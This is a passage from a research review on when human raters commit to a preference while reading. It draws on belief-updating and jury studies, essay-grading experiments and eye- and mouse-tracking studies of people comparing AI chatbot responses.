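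Averages also hide large differences between people. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) showed people four signals of the coloured-ball type, each pointing to one of two hidden states, and asked for their belief after each signal. Three signals agreed and one conflicted with them. The position of the conflicting signal affected only a quarter to a third of participants. Among them, final belief in the state that most signals pointed to was 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and they often ended up favouring the wrong state. If raters are like this, a slight recency effect in a dataset may come from a few people who are strongly influenced by whatever they read last, while the order hardly affects the others.

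Sarnoff also tested the step-by-step rule's assumption that the current opinion contains everything a person needs from the past. If that were true, someone at 70% would respond to a new signal in the same way whether they had reached 70% themselves or the experimenter had told them to start there. Instead, most participants ended up with more extreme beliefs, by up to 15 points, when they had built up the opinion themselves. They seemed to be thinking about the signals as a group, which the rule leaves out.

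The book chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* reports a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, whose results "undermine key assumptions" of the belief-adjustment model. The amount and type of information, how much people must rely on recall, and whether they are accountable for their answer all probably affect how they weight early and late information. Rating tasks vary on all of these. For example, NVIDIA raters have to justify their choice in writing, unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena. The belief-adjustment model is still useful for explaining how recency could arise, but it can't show which passages count most in a given label.

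### Fitting the evidence into one story

In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors use the evidence to build a narrative of what happened, rather than keeping a running total, and then look for the verdict that fits it best. They accept a story if it covers the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative. A late piece of evidence can therefore change how they interpret everything before it, which a rule that adds or subtracts one item at a time can't easily capture.

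If people judge in this way, which side speaks last should matter little, and Qiao and Lagnado suggest that this may be why they found no order effect in final judgments. However, Pennington and Hastie found that jurors decided differently when the evidence followed the sequence of events than when it was grouped by legal issue, since the first arrangement makes a story easier to build. For a rater, the equivalent of a story might be an explanation such as "A understood the problem and B is padding". A response might therefore be rated more favourably if it sets out its points in a sensible order, whether its best point comes early or late.

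Engel and colleagues looked for direct signs of this process. Before the trial, their participants rated how convincing each kind of evidence was in an unrelated everyday setting, such as whether an eyewitness's confidence made it likely that a certain colleague had brought flowers to the office. After the verdict, they rated the evidence again as part of the case. Their ratings had shifted towards the verdict they had chosen, by about 4% of the scale in the first study and 5% in the second. This small change, called a coherence shift, means that people's opinions of the parts depend partly on their conclusion about the whole. A rater who has chosen A may afterwards consider A's good passages a little better, and its mistakes a little less serious, than they seemed at first.

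Coherence doesn't rule out order effects, however. Engel and colleagues point out that an early interpretation could affect how people interpret later evidence and produce primacy, while late evidence could get extra attention and produce recency. Their participants showed both coherence shifts and recency. The story model is hard to test by looking at order effects alone because it is compatible with almost any of them.

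### When the question comes before the end

An ordinary preference label is an end-of-sequence response, which means the rater gives a single answer after reading both texts. Raters may still silently update an opinion as they read, but experiments in which people report their opinion after every item may describe a process that the ordinary rating task doesn't produce. To learn when a preference forms, a researcher would naturally ask raters for their opinion as they read, and some developers already collect a label for every step of a solution. But asking for an opinion partway through might change the answer.

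*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) describes experiments in which people who believed in homeopathy read about individual studies that supported it and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the third experiment, with 516 people, some also had to rate how trustworthy research on homeopathy was after reading the first text. In this group, those who read the favourable studies first were 18 percentage points more likely to give up their belief than those who read the consensus first. Among people who weren't asked for a rating, those who read the favourable studies first were 3 points less likely to give up their belief, which was not a significant difference. Plausibly, people who had just said they trusted the research found it awkward to dismiss it when it went against them. The comparison between the two groups was exploratory,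 so it needs repeating.

Other studies disagree on whether asking for an early judgment affects the final one. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites an experiment in which giving a tentative verdict affected the final verdicts of students acting as jurors. Engel and colleagues asked about half of their participants which way they were leaning after half the evidence, and found that asking had no significant effect on the outcome. Most of those asked could report a leaning, but many later abandoned it. In the larger study, a statistical model fitted to their answers estimated that about 60% leaned towards "guilty" after the incriminating half, but only 33% finally convicted. When the other half came first, the figures were 12% and 58%.

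NVIDIA's procedure already includes something like an early question, because raters score each response separately before they compare the two. Suppose a rater gives a response about basil four out of five for correctness, then learns from the other response that basil needs sun. They can go back and lower the score, or stand by it and let it influence the comparison. Qiao and Lagnado's results are mildly reassuring, since asking for a judgment after one side's evidence and before the other's didn't produce a significant order effect, but the homeopathy results are less reassuring.

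Testing the timing of questions on language models, which are cheaper than raters, wouldn't settle how timing affects people. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) compared asking models for a judgment while the evidence was coming in with asking only at the end. The timing pushed the order effects of models and people in opposite directions. Many models diverged from human behaviour, and the biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) also describes order effects in language models that researchers have not reported in people. A developer who tested a new rating interface on simulated raters could therefore choose the design that makes the order effect worse for human raters.

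## When graders of a single text make up their minds

Grading an essay is much like rating an AI response. The grader reads a few hundred words by a stranger, often in a hurry, and gives them one overall score. Examiners call this holistic scoring, but the term refers only to the single score, and a holistic scorer may still judge incrementally. Since the 1980s, critics of large writing tests have accused graders of something closer to early commitment, forming an opinion in the first few lines and skimming the rest.

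### Errors in the first half or the second half

Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, tested this accusation in a real exam. Students at Georgia's public universities had to pass a one-hour essay test to get a bachelor's degree. Three composition teachers scored each essay from 1 (fail) to 4, and students needed at least two scores of 2 or more. Gardiner took 20 old essays from around the pass mark and made two versions of each. One had 16 errors, such as misspellings and sentence fragments, in its first half and three in its second. The other had the reverse. Helpers copied the essays by hand onto official test paper, and the organisers mixed them in with real ones at a 1998 scoring session. The 88 teachers didn't know about the experiment, and none saw both versions of an essay.

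Essays with most of their errors in the first half averaged 1.87, and those with most in the second half averaged 2.15. Error position accounted for 21% of the variance in scores, after setting aside the other sources that Gardiner measured. The difference was largest among good scores: 17 of the 60 scores for late-error essays were 3 or 4, compared with 5 of the 60 for early-error essays.

Four of the 20 essays failed in each group, so the same number of students would have passed. However, the edited essays were further from the pass mark than Gardiner had intended. Half of the originals had failed, but only a fifth of the edited versions did, so a small change in scores was less likely to change whether an essay passed.

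Gardiner concluded that teachers rarely revised the impressions they formed in the first half. That may be right, but he collected only final scores, which have other possible explanations. The teachers may have skimmed the second half, or read it carefully and given it less weight. Early errors may also have made them less charitable towards everything that followed. No version had few errors throughout, so the experiment can't show how much the late errors lowered the scores.

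### Scores that change from paragraph to paragraph

To find out how opinions changed during reading, Gardiner asked 12 experienced graders from the same testing programme to read essays on a computer. The essays averaged 443 words in five paragraphs, which appeared one at a time. After each paragraph, the graders scored the essay based on what they had read so far. They could scroll back to earlier paragraphs. The scale had 40 points, ten for each step of the original four-point scale.

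Gardiner varied three features of the essays. Dense errors came in the first or the second half, as before. The introduction either stated the essay's main claim immediately or led up to it more skilfully. The essay either followed the plan set out in its introduction or departed from it in the second or fourth paragraph. There were two essays for each of the 12 combinations. The graders also read 18 other essays of varying quality, so that the test essays wouldn't all seem alike.

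In seven of the 12 combinations, the average score never changed significantly from one paragraph to another. Essays with a plain introduction, early errors and an early departure from the plan scored 18.4 after the first paragraph and 18.7 after the last, although most of the errors were in the first half. Graders responded more to changes in essays that had a skilful introduction and kept to their plan. When the errors came early, the average rose from 19.4 after the second paragraph to 22.7 at the end. When they came late, it fell from 23.9 after the third paragraph to 21.0 after the fourth, then recovered to 22.0. Gardiner suggests that graders may find it harder to notice changes in one kind of fault when an essay has several.

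Averaging across all 12 combinations shows more revision than the seven unchanged ones suggest.

| Average score after | Early errors | Late errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| Paragraph 2 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 3.4 |
| Paragraph 3 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 3.3 |
| Paragraph 4 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| Paragraph 5 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 1.4 |

The gap shrank by more than half between the second paragraph and the last, and the effect of the errors' position differed significantly between paragraphs. Within a single combination, a change had to reach about two points to be significant. Even in the seven "unchanged" combinations, scores moved in the expected direction between the third paragraph and the last, but by only about 0.1 to 1 point. The graders therefore kept updating their opinions, but not enough to cancel the advantage of starting without errors.

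The final gap is also less certain than the one in the real examination. Gardiner compared two versions of the same essay in the examination, but here each combination used different essays, and the effect of error position varied between them. Six pairs of combinations differed only in where the errors came. Late errors led to significantly higher final scores in two of these pairs and slightly lower ones in another two. Gardiner acknowledges that asking for a score after every paragraph could make graders pay more attention to their running impressions than usual. They may also have been reluctant to change a score they had just entered.

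Both experiments point towards primacy, although the belief-adjustment model predicts recency for a short series of complex items, which is a reasonable description of a five-paragraph essay. The mock jurors who judged a murder case piece by piece did show recency. The results may differ because the jurors learned something new from each piece of evidence, whereas a grader who has seen ten errors may learn little from an eleventh.

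### Portfolios of three essays

Gardiner's third experiment had a different result. The same 12 graders scored 15 portfolios, each containing three essays supposedly by one student. In nine portfolios, all three essays had previously received the same score. In the other six, one essay's previous score differed from the other two, either a 3 with two 1s or a 1 with two 3s, and that essay was placed first, second or third in the portfolio.

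Graders gave an average of 1.19 to portfolios of three essays that had earlier scored 1, 2.11 to portfolios of 2s and 2.81 to portfolios of 3s. They gave an average of 1.86 to portfolios with one strong essay and two weak ones, and 2.19 to those with one weak essay and two strong ones. Averaging the essays' earlier scores would give 1.67 and 2.33, so the graders came fairly close to weighing the three essays equally. The position of the essay that differed from the other two had no significant effect.

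Gardiner had only 12 graders and one portfolio for each arrangement, so the experiment could have missed a modest order effect. Five of the 12 graders failed the portfolio with the strong essay last, two failed the one with the strong essay first, and one failed the one with it second. These differences weren't significant, and the portfolios contained different essays, but the experiment doesn't rule out primacy.

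The graders were the same people as in the paragraph experiment, so the different result can't come from their personalities or general training. The most obvious change was that Gardiner told them to "suspend judgment" until they had read the whole portfolio, an instruction that neither earlier experiment included. But he notes that in some earlier research, explicit directions had little effect on how people rated compositions.

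The material was different too. A portfolio is made up of separate essays, so a grader can score each one and average the results, which is harder to do with the two halves of an essay. An essay two grades better or worse than the essays around it is also easier to notice than a change in the number of errors. Finally, graders scored each portfolio only once, at the end, so they had no earlier score to defend.

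Dividing the material into separate texts probably isn't enough by itself to keep graders from deciding early. Gardiner describes a study by Hamp-Lyons and Condon in which graders often reported deciding on a portfolio's score during the first or second of its four texts. Those portfolios were less uniform than Gardiner's, which may have made their contents harder to average. Nobody in these studies graded the same portfolios with and without the instruction to wait, so its effect is uncertain.

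### Early decisions and agreement between graders

Graders also differ in how early they decide. Wolfe (2005), in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, studied 36 graders of narrative essays by tenth-grade students. He divided them into three groups of 12 by how well their scores agreed with those of other graders. They then scored 24 essays while thinking aloud.

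| | High agreement | Medium agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with other graders (1 is perfect) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Average number of times a grader named a score before finishing an essay | 0.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Share of evaluative comments made while breaking off from reading | 6% | 31% | 24% |
| Share made after reading but before naming a score | 57% | 34% | 33% |

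The remaining comments explained a score or suggested how the writer could improve. Graders in the high-agreement group tended to read the whole essay, review its strengths and weaknesses, then choose a score. The others more often stopped to evaluate a passage, then read on and updated their decision. Wolfe compares the first approach to how experts in other fields make sense of a whole problem before trying to solve it.

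Wolfe's groups show a correlation between waiting and agreement, which doesn't establish that waiting makes people better graders. Graders can agree without being accurate, and those who know the scoring guide well may agree with each other no matter when they decide. The high-agreement group used the guide's vocabulary in 47% of its evaluative comments, compared with 34% in the other groups. Early decisions also didn't increase steadily as agreement fell. The middle group made the most, though the numbers varied so much within that group that a few people probably made many of them.

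A grader who doesn't name a score may still have one in mind. Gardiner raises this possibility about an earlier study by Brian Huot, which concluded that trained graders withheld judgment until they had read the whole essay. Huot didn't address whether graders privately form tentative judgments as they read, or how much such judgments affect the final score. It's also unclear whether Wolfe's high-agreement graders formed an opinion only at the end or formed one earlier without saying so.

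Graders can even start judging a text before they read it. In Wolfe's example transcript, the grader's first comment is that the student didn't use paragraphs, which was clear "before reading anything". Raters of AI responses can also see headings, lists and length at a glance, so a first leaning may come from the layout alone.

### What writing teachers look at

Eye tracking lets researchers study graders without asking them to talk. In *Assessment of L2 Student Writing*, Eckstein, Casper and colleagues (2018) recorded the eye movements of ten teachers as they graded a 339-word essay by a university student whose first language was Mandarin. Five taught composition, mainly in a required first-year course, and five taught writing to learners of English as a second language. The researchers had marked the passages that mattered for the essay's argument, organisation, word choice and grammar.

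On a first reading, the second-language teachers skipped 52% of the argument passages and 71% of the grammar errors. The composition teachers skipped 28% and 47%. But the second-language teachers returned to the text more often and spent an average of 55 seconds on all the marked passages, compared with 44 seconds for the composition teachers. Eckstein and colleagues concluded that the second-language teachers skimmed for something to base a grade on, while the composition teachers delayed their decision until they had read the whole text.

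The evidence for skimming is stronger than the evidence for delayed judgment, because a teacher can decide in the first paragraph and still read steadily to the end. In interviews afterwards, composition teachers tended to report making more judgments on their first reading, while second-language teachers said they first read to get to know the text, then returned for a closer look. If these accounts are right, the second-language teachers may have decided later. Eckstein and colleagues based their interpretation partly on earlier think-aloud research, including Wolfe's, so their study isn't fully independent support for it.

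The study was also very small, with five teachers per group. The statistical tests treated each teacher's reading of each passage as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than so few people can justify. When Eckstein, Schramm and Matthews returned to the subject in *The Effects of Teacher Background* (2023), they knew of only one earlier eye-tracking study of such differences in how teachers read, the one from 2018. The 2018 study is still a useful warning about interpreting skipped words in any rating task, because the teachers who skipped more at first also reread more later.

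### Judging whether a document answers a query

People who evaluate search engines also judge single texts, but they decide only whether a document is relevant to a query. *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement* (2018) tracked people's eyes during this task and collected the passages they marked as relevant. It proposed that readers first make a preliminary judgment of relevance, then read the rest in light of that judgment. In the terms used for raters, the preliminary judgment is a leaning, which further reading could strengthen or reverse.

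People may reject a document sooner than they accept one, because they can abandon it after an unpromising start. But if one useful paragraph is enough to make a document relevant, a careful judge can accept it on reaching that paragraph and must read everything before rejecting it. The two-stage model is compatible with either order. Gardiner's paragraph scores give a little evidence that bad first impressions are no firmer than good ones. Between the third paragraph and the last, the average score rose by about one point for early-error essays and fell by about one point for late-error essays.

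### From one essay to two responses

A grader compares an essay with a standard learned in advance, so they can decide on a score in the first paragraph. A rater comparing two AI responses may dislike the first, but can't yet know whether the second is worse. If raters commit to a preference early, they would therefore usually do so while reading the second response, unless they look at both openings before reading either response in full.

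In some ways, a pair of responses is more like a portfolio than an essay. Raters can form an opinion of each response separately, as NVIDIA's procedure asks, and then weigh the two opinions equally. But each response is a continuous text, like an essay, so raters could give too much weight to its opening without favouring whichever response they read first. Swapping the order of the two responses wouldn't reveal this bias.

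Small effects of position may also matter more in a comparison. In the Georgia examination, the position of the errors changed the average score by only 0.28 points and did not change the pass rate. But if one of the 60 scores for late-error essays is paired at random with one of the 60 for early-error essays, the late-error score is higher 38% of the time, lower 18% of the time, and tied 44% of the time. Without a tie option, a rater would have to choose even in the tied cases. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the graders saw one version at a time. A rater who saw both versions side by side might notice that they contained the same number of errors.

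These results are harder to apply to raters because graders and raters differ in training and speed. The Georgia graders had practised with model essays and had to maintain good agreement with their colleagues, yet the position of the errors affected their scores. Raters who must check facts and explain their choice in writing have more reason to read the later passages carefully than visitors to Chatbot Arena do.

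Student essays and AI responses also have different flaws. Students who make many spelling mistakes in their first paragraph will usually make more in their fourth, so judging an ordinary essay by its opening is a reasonable shortcut, and Gardiner had to edit his essays to make that shortcut fail. AI models rarely misspell words. They are more likely to make a false claim or write a faulty line of code, and either can follow several paragraphs of fluent, accurate text.

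## What eye and mouse tracking shows when raters compare two responses

An error that follows several paragraphs of fluent text can affect the label only if the rater reads that far. Since 2025, four groups of researchers have recorded the eye or mouse movements of people judging AI responses. The recordings show which passages people skip, dwell on and return to. The instrument affects how detailed the recordings are and how naturally people read.

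### Three ways to record reading

A laboratory eye tracker films the eyes with an infrared camera and calculates where on the screen they point. The trackers in the two laboratory studies below took 60 measurements a second, or about 15 during a typical fixation. To tell which word someone is looking at in normally spaced text, a tracker must be accurate to about 0.3–0.6 degrees of visual angle, according to *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025). Half a degree is about half a centimetre on a screen 55 centimetres away. Most trackers have errors of 0.2 to 1.1 degrees, which head movements and long sessions increase. Researchers therefore tend to use short texts and ask people to keep still, which isn't how most raters work.

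Webcams are cheaper, and raters can use them at home. A popular program called WebGazer uses the appearance of people's eyes to estimate where they are looking. WebGazer's developers measured an average error of 4.17 degrees, according to Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues (2023) in *WebQAmGaze*. That is about four centimetres at the same distance, enough to cover several lines of text. In *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026), the median error for people looking at pictures was 3.72 degrees with webcams and 0.76 in the laboratory. Ribeiro and colleagues still found moderate to strong correlations between reading measures from webcams and from a commercial tracker. But they also describe a study in which webcams distinguished left from right better than up from down, which is a problem when lines are close together. According to *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), webcams are valid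 for large areas of the screen or long looks. A webcam can therefore show which of two responses a rater is reading, but usually not which word.

In mouse-reveal reading, all the text is blurry except for a small area around the cursor, so the cursor's path shows which words people uncovered and for how long. Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, tried the method on passages that already had eye-tracking data. The time people spent on each word correlated well with the eye-tracking times, and better than times from self-paced reading, an older method in which people press a key to see each new word. Sometimes people stopped on individual words, much as the eyes do, and sometimes they moved the mouse steadily along the line and slowed at difficult points. *MouseView.js* describes a similar tool for pictures. When the same people viewed pairs of pictures with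 the mouse and with an eye tracker, they divided their time between the pictures in much the same way under both methods.

Mouse-reveal reading works over the internet and can locate a reader's attention to within a word or so. It also changes how people read, because the hand is slower than the eye and the blur hides the next few words, which readers normally glimpse in advance. To see how the other response begins, a rater has to move the mouse there instead of just glancing at it.

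### What raters reread

De Langis and colleagues used mouse-reveal reading to create PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons with a record of how raters read each one. They randomly sampled the comparisons from the "helpful" part of a public Anthropic dataset, excluding the longest tenth and pairs of trivially short responses. Prompts averaged 84 words, chosen responses 142 and rejected responses 130. They recruited 300 native English speakers online to judge ten pairs each, so three people judged every pair. The two responses appeared side by side in random order. The researchers told raters to read as normally as possible, read both responses carefully and reread anything they wanted to.

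The researchers divided the screen into three sections, the prompt and the two responses, and counted a visit to a section only if the cursor stayed there for at least a second. Returning to a section counted as rereading it. Visiting all three sections takes at least two moves, from the prompt to one response and then to the other, and raters made 2.47 moves on average.

Raters reread at least one section for a second or longer in 54% of trials. In the other 46%, they chose without doing so, and their preference must have formed either while they were reading or from memory soon afterwards. Hastie and Park called these two processes on-line and memory-based judgment. The recordings don't show which one occurred.

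Raters reread the response they went on to choose in 38.4% of trials, the rejected one in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting, which would mean these raters already had a preference when they went back. But a rater could also return to a response undecided and come to prefer it while rereading, and people often look more at an option shortly before choosing it. The cursor's path would be the same in either case. Some of the returns may also have been pauses on the way to the button, although the one-second rule should have removed most of these.

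In 17.7% of trials, raters went back and forth between the two responses. This looks like indecision, and the labels give that reading some support. Raters who disagreed with each other about a pair went back and forth more often than raters who agreed, took slightly longer routes (2.56 moves against 2.42), and spent more time per word (338 milliseconds against 315). However, rereading in general was more common among raters who agreed. Perhaps careful raters both reread and agree more, or perhaps a pair with an obvious winner needs only one quick check. These are correlations, and agreement was low throughout, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

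De Langis and colleagues found no relationship between how similar two responses were in meaning and how often people reread them. Individual habits seemed to matter, but most people reread in some of their ten trials but not others.

Raters did not significantly favor the first or second response. This is mild evidence against a strong primacy or recency effect between responses, at least when both are on the screen together. Raters could still give extra weight to the opening of each response, as in Gardiner's essay grading.

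### What raters skip

A word counted as covered if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Raters covered 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the responses. Readers normally pass quickly over words like "the" and "a", so the gaps are partly due to normal reading rather than carelessness.

Raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. (These counts must use a looser definition of reading than the coverage figures, since 45% of a typical response would be about 60 words.) They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially if they ended up rejecting it. De Langis and colleagues concluded that raters form their judgments "mid-text" and often decide without finishing the responses.

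There is good evidence that raters often choose without reading everything. If a rater never uncovers the last two sentences of response B, those sentences can't have influenced the choice. But this doesn't show when the rater formed a preference. A rater could stop near the end of B with no preference, think for a few seconds and only then choose A, making a holistic judgment based on incomplete reading.

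"Mid-text" also seems too early for the average rater. Raters skipped about 17% of the words in a rejected response and 11% in a chosen one. Even if all the skipped words had come at the end, the average rater would have read five-sixths of the rejected response before stopping. The average could be the same if a minority stopped halfway and the majority read everything, so the conclusion may be right about some raters.

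People also skip endings for reasons other than having decided. They may be bored, particularly after uncovering several hundred words with a mouse for a small payment. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 commented on the mouse method, and seven complained that it slowed them down. The endings may also be easy to guess. One response in the dataset ends with a line about hoping it was helpful and an offer of more recipes, which a rater who has seen a few chatbot responses can recognise from the first words. Raters who speed up towards the end might also take in words too quickly for the analysis to count them.

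Boredom and predictable endings would affect both responses, so they probably don't explain why raters skipped more words in the response they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters recognise a poor response early and read less of it. Rereading could explain part of the gap, since a word skipped at first but read on a second visit no longer counts as skipped, and raters made more second visits to the response they chose. A rough calculation suggests that rereading doesn't explain all of it. If raters first skipped equal numbers of words in both responses, those who reread had skipped as many as everyone else, and they read every skipped word on the second visit, the different rates of rereading would produce a gap of about 3.8 words, compared with the actual gap of 6.1.

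The remaining pattern has several possible explanations. Raters may have skipped the end of B because they had already turned against it, or they may have turned against it because they missed something good at the end. Poor responses may also have duller endings. The data can't distinguish these explanations because nobody asked the raters which response they favored as they read.

Skipping text had no visible effect on agreement. Pairs of raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. Perhaps the unread endings rarely contained anything that would have changed the choice. But agreement was so low overall that this comparison could easily miss a modest effect. It also doesn't test whether unread endings distort what a reward model learns.

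### Reading on an ordinary screen

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) let people read without any blur. The crowd workers, 59 of whom remained after quality checks, chose topics they wanted to know more about. In one version, each worker asked at least three questions, and two AI models answered side by side. The worker had to pick the better answer before asking the next question. A webcam and the worker's own mouse tracked the worker's position in the text about ten times a second. The dataset, IFLLM, contains 695 of these pairwise tasks and 641 in which people saw only one response at a time.

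This study is closer to how people use a chatbot than the other three, because the readers wrote the questions and could scroll, glance and skim as usual. The tradeoff is less precise tracking, which mouse data help to offset only with long responses, where people have to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. With short responses, eye and mouse positions were only weakly correlated.

On average, people gave most attention to the early part of a response, especially a long one. They reached the end of short responses quickly and then reread them. They also read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one. Giving more attention to the early part doesn't mean that people decided early. Everyone who reads a response sees its opening, but only some reach its end, so the opening would get more attention on average even if nobody spent extra time on it.

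Exactly where people looked is also uncertain. They seemed to concentrate on the opening words of the right-hand response, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines in the left-hand one. Chang and colleagues conclude that the layout changes where people look, which is plausible. But the start of a line in the right-hand box and the end of a line in the left-hand box are both near the middle of the screen, so if the webcam's estimates tended to drift towards the middle, they would produce some of the same pattern.

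Individual recordings did not resemble the average. People jumped backwards and forwards, and the same person read differently from one question to the next. Chang and colleagues sorted the recordings into groups. In the most familiar pattern, people read the response and then paused to rate it or type the next question. Others read steadily to the end, read up to a certain point and then went back, or hardly read the response at all. In many of these sessions, the label did not come from a complete reading in order.

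Chang and colleagues then tested whether the recordings could predict which response people preferred. Models that used only the text were correct about 55% of the time, close to chance. The responses came from good models, and few readers knew enough about the topics to catch mistakes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% using features of the mouse and eye movements. It reached 63% without the eye data and 61% without the mouse data.

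The 64% is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by training a forest on all the comparisons, including those they later used for testing. A forest with all the features, which avoids this problem, was right 61% of the time. That is still better than using the text alone, but it leaves many of the raters' choices unexplained.

Several of the most useful features measured how long people spent on each response. People were also more likely to prefer the right-hand response the further they read into it. This agrees with PreferRead's finding that people skip more of the response they reject, and in both cases it is unclear which is the cause and which is the effect.

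The features describe the whole session, so they don't show when a preference began to affect reading. Chang and colleagues did divide each session into 20 equal periods and calculate the average reading position in each, and the forest mostly kept the periods at the beginning and end. This doesn't establish that preferences form at the start or finish. A person's position in one period is closely related to their position in the next, so a forest can discard a useful period because a neighbouring one contains much the same information. The last periods may also include behaviour that follows the decision. A forecast based only on the first ten seconds would be more informative.

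In the tasks that showed one response at a time, people compared each answer with the one before it and preferred the current answer 70% of the time. This could be recency bias, but the two answers were to different questions, and later questions may have got better answers because they followed up on earlier ones. Showing both responses at once, as in PreferRead, may help prevent such a bias.

### Time spent on better and worse responses

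The two laboratory studies measured reading in finer detail, but they showed responses one at a time, so they couldn't record people moving between them. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) studied 24 highly educated readers. For each of 360 prompts from OASST1, a public dataset in which volunteers had ranked several responses to each prompt, they chose the two responses furthest apart in the ranking. Participants read and rated one response, then the other, and then picked the better one. The responses averaged 58 words. Readers' eyes landed on only about half of the words, so the 55% coverage in PreferRead looks fairly normal.

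People spent more time per word on the rejected responses, looked at each word more often, and took longer on their first look at a word. All three differences were small. The effect on total time per word was 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected response took longer per word in roughly 58% of pairs. The effect on the first look was almost as large, at 0.18.

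The difference in first looks suggests that people read better and worse responses differently from the moment they reach the words, because returning to a word adds to the total time but can't lengthen the first look. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues didn't report how much of the remaining difference came from later visits, so it is unclear whether rereading added much.

But the longer looks at rejected responses needn't be a sign of dislike, because at least part of the effect seems to come from the words themselves. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also used a program that predicts eye movements from text alone. It too predicted longer total times and longer first looks for the rejected responses, but not the difference in the number of looks. In the smaller set of pairs that all three assigned readers had judged, the measured differences were significant but none of the predicted ones was. Rejected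 responses may contain more odd or clumsy phrases, which slow readers down whatever they think of the response.

The chosen responses were also longer, and people may move faster through long texts. But these responses used longer words on average, which should have slowed people down. Skin sensors, which measure arousal through sweat, gave almost identical average readings for chosen and rejected responses.

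The most serious limitation is that "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the original volunteers' ranking. The participants' own choices matched that ranking only 58% of the time, so in many trials they preferred the "rejected" response. The study shows how people read responses that others ranked higher or lower, but it is much weaker evidence of how their own preferences develop.

In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem, because their main analysis used readers' eye movements to predict scores that other people had given the same texts in an earlier dataset, MT-Bench. Their own dataset, GREAT, comes from 38 university students whose first language wasn't English. Each student read 15 pairs of short texts, one text after the other, then saw both together and rated their preference on a five-point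 scale. These ratings matched the MT-Bench scores in 80% of cases, a much better match than in OASST-ETC.

Readers made more backward eye movements on higher-scoring texts and spent more time looking per pixel of text, but their total fixation time was lower. He and colleagues had predicted that people would spend less time per pixel on better texts. They found the opposite but still counted it as support for their hypothesis, arguing that more time meant greater engagement. Either account is reasonable on its own. The eye measures may also partly reflect text length, which the analysis didn't control for. Together, the three measures accounted for only about 10% of the variation in scores.

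The students' own ratings were also hard to predict. For strong preferences, a model using only the text was right 60% of the time, and adding eye movements raised this to at most 64%. When He and colleagues included weak preferences and ties, eye movements improved accuracy by less than two percentage points, to at most 51.7%.

All the measures in GREAT are totals for reading a whole text. A backward movement could be a quick correction in the first sentence or a return to the beginning after reaching the end, so the data as reported can't show whether the differences arose on a first pass or a second. Backward movements made up 44% of all eye movements, a high share that may include noise or the sweep from the end of one line to the start of the next.

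Students took an average of 21 seconds to read each text, but once both texts were on the screen, most rated the pair quickly, most often in about six seconds. That is too little time to reread two 65-word texts, so their preferences must have depended heavily on what they remembered from the first reading, whether that was an opinion of each text or just some details. Their first reading took about 330 milliseconds a word, close to the pace of the raters in PreferRead. Those raters were native speakers, who would normally read faster, so the mouse probably did slow them down.

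### Where the four studies agree and differ

| Study | Readers and method | Whose preference | What went with the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | 300 people, mouse-reveal, responses side by side | The reader's own | Fewer skipped words, more rereading |
| Chang and colleagues | 59 people, webcam and mouse, responses side by side | The reader's own | More time, reading further |
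| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 people, laboratory tracker, one response at a time | Earlier volunteers' | Less time and fewer looks per word |
| He and colleagues | 38 people, laboratory tracker, one response at a time | Mainly earlier raters' | More time per pixel, more backward movements, less total fixation time |

All four groups found a modest connection between how people read a response and how well it was rated. Both studies with side-by-side responses also found that attention falls off towards the end, at least in longer responses, and that people read the text in very different orders. The laboratory studies did not report which part of a response people read most closely.

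Findings from eye and mouse tracking seem to conflict on whether raters spend more or less time on the response they prefer. Both findings can be true if a bad response takes more effort per word but people read less of it. A rater might stop at an odd sentence in response B, reread it, and then skip the last paragraph. An example from PreferRead shows how little a long look reveals about preference. One rater, comparing suggestions for flavouring beef patties, dwelt on a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the response that contained the claim.

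The studies also differ in whose preference they tried to explain, and this may matter more than the difference in instruments. If a reader likes a response that other people rejected, de Langis and colleagues would class it as chosen and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues as rejected. This alone could explain some of the apparent disagreement.

### Why the recordings can't date the commitment point

Even a perfect record of where a rater looked would not show when they formed a preference. In the basil example, the holistic rater has no preference until they finish both responses. If response B is clumsily written, this rater will still hesitate over its words, get bored with it sooner and skip more of its ending. A researcher who sorts the recordings by final choice would then find a difference in how the rater read the two responses, starting in the first few lines, even though the rater had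 no preference until the end. The recording of a rater who formed a preference early would look much the same.

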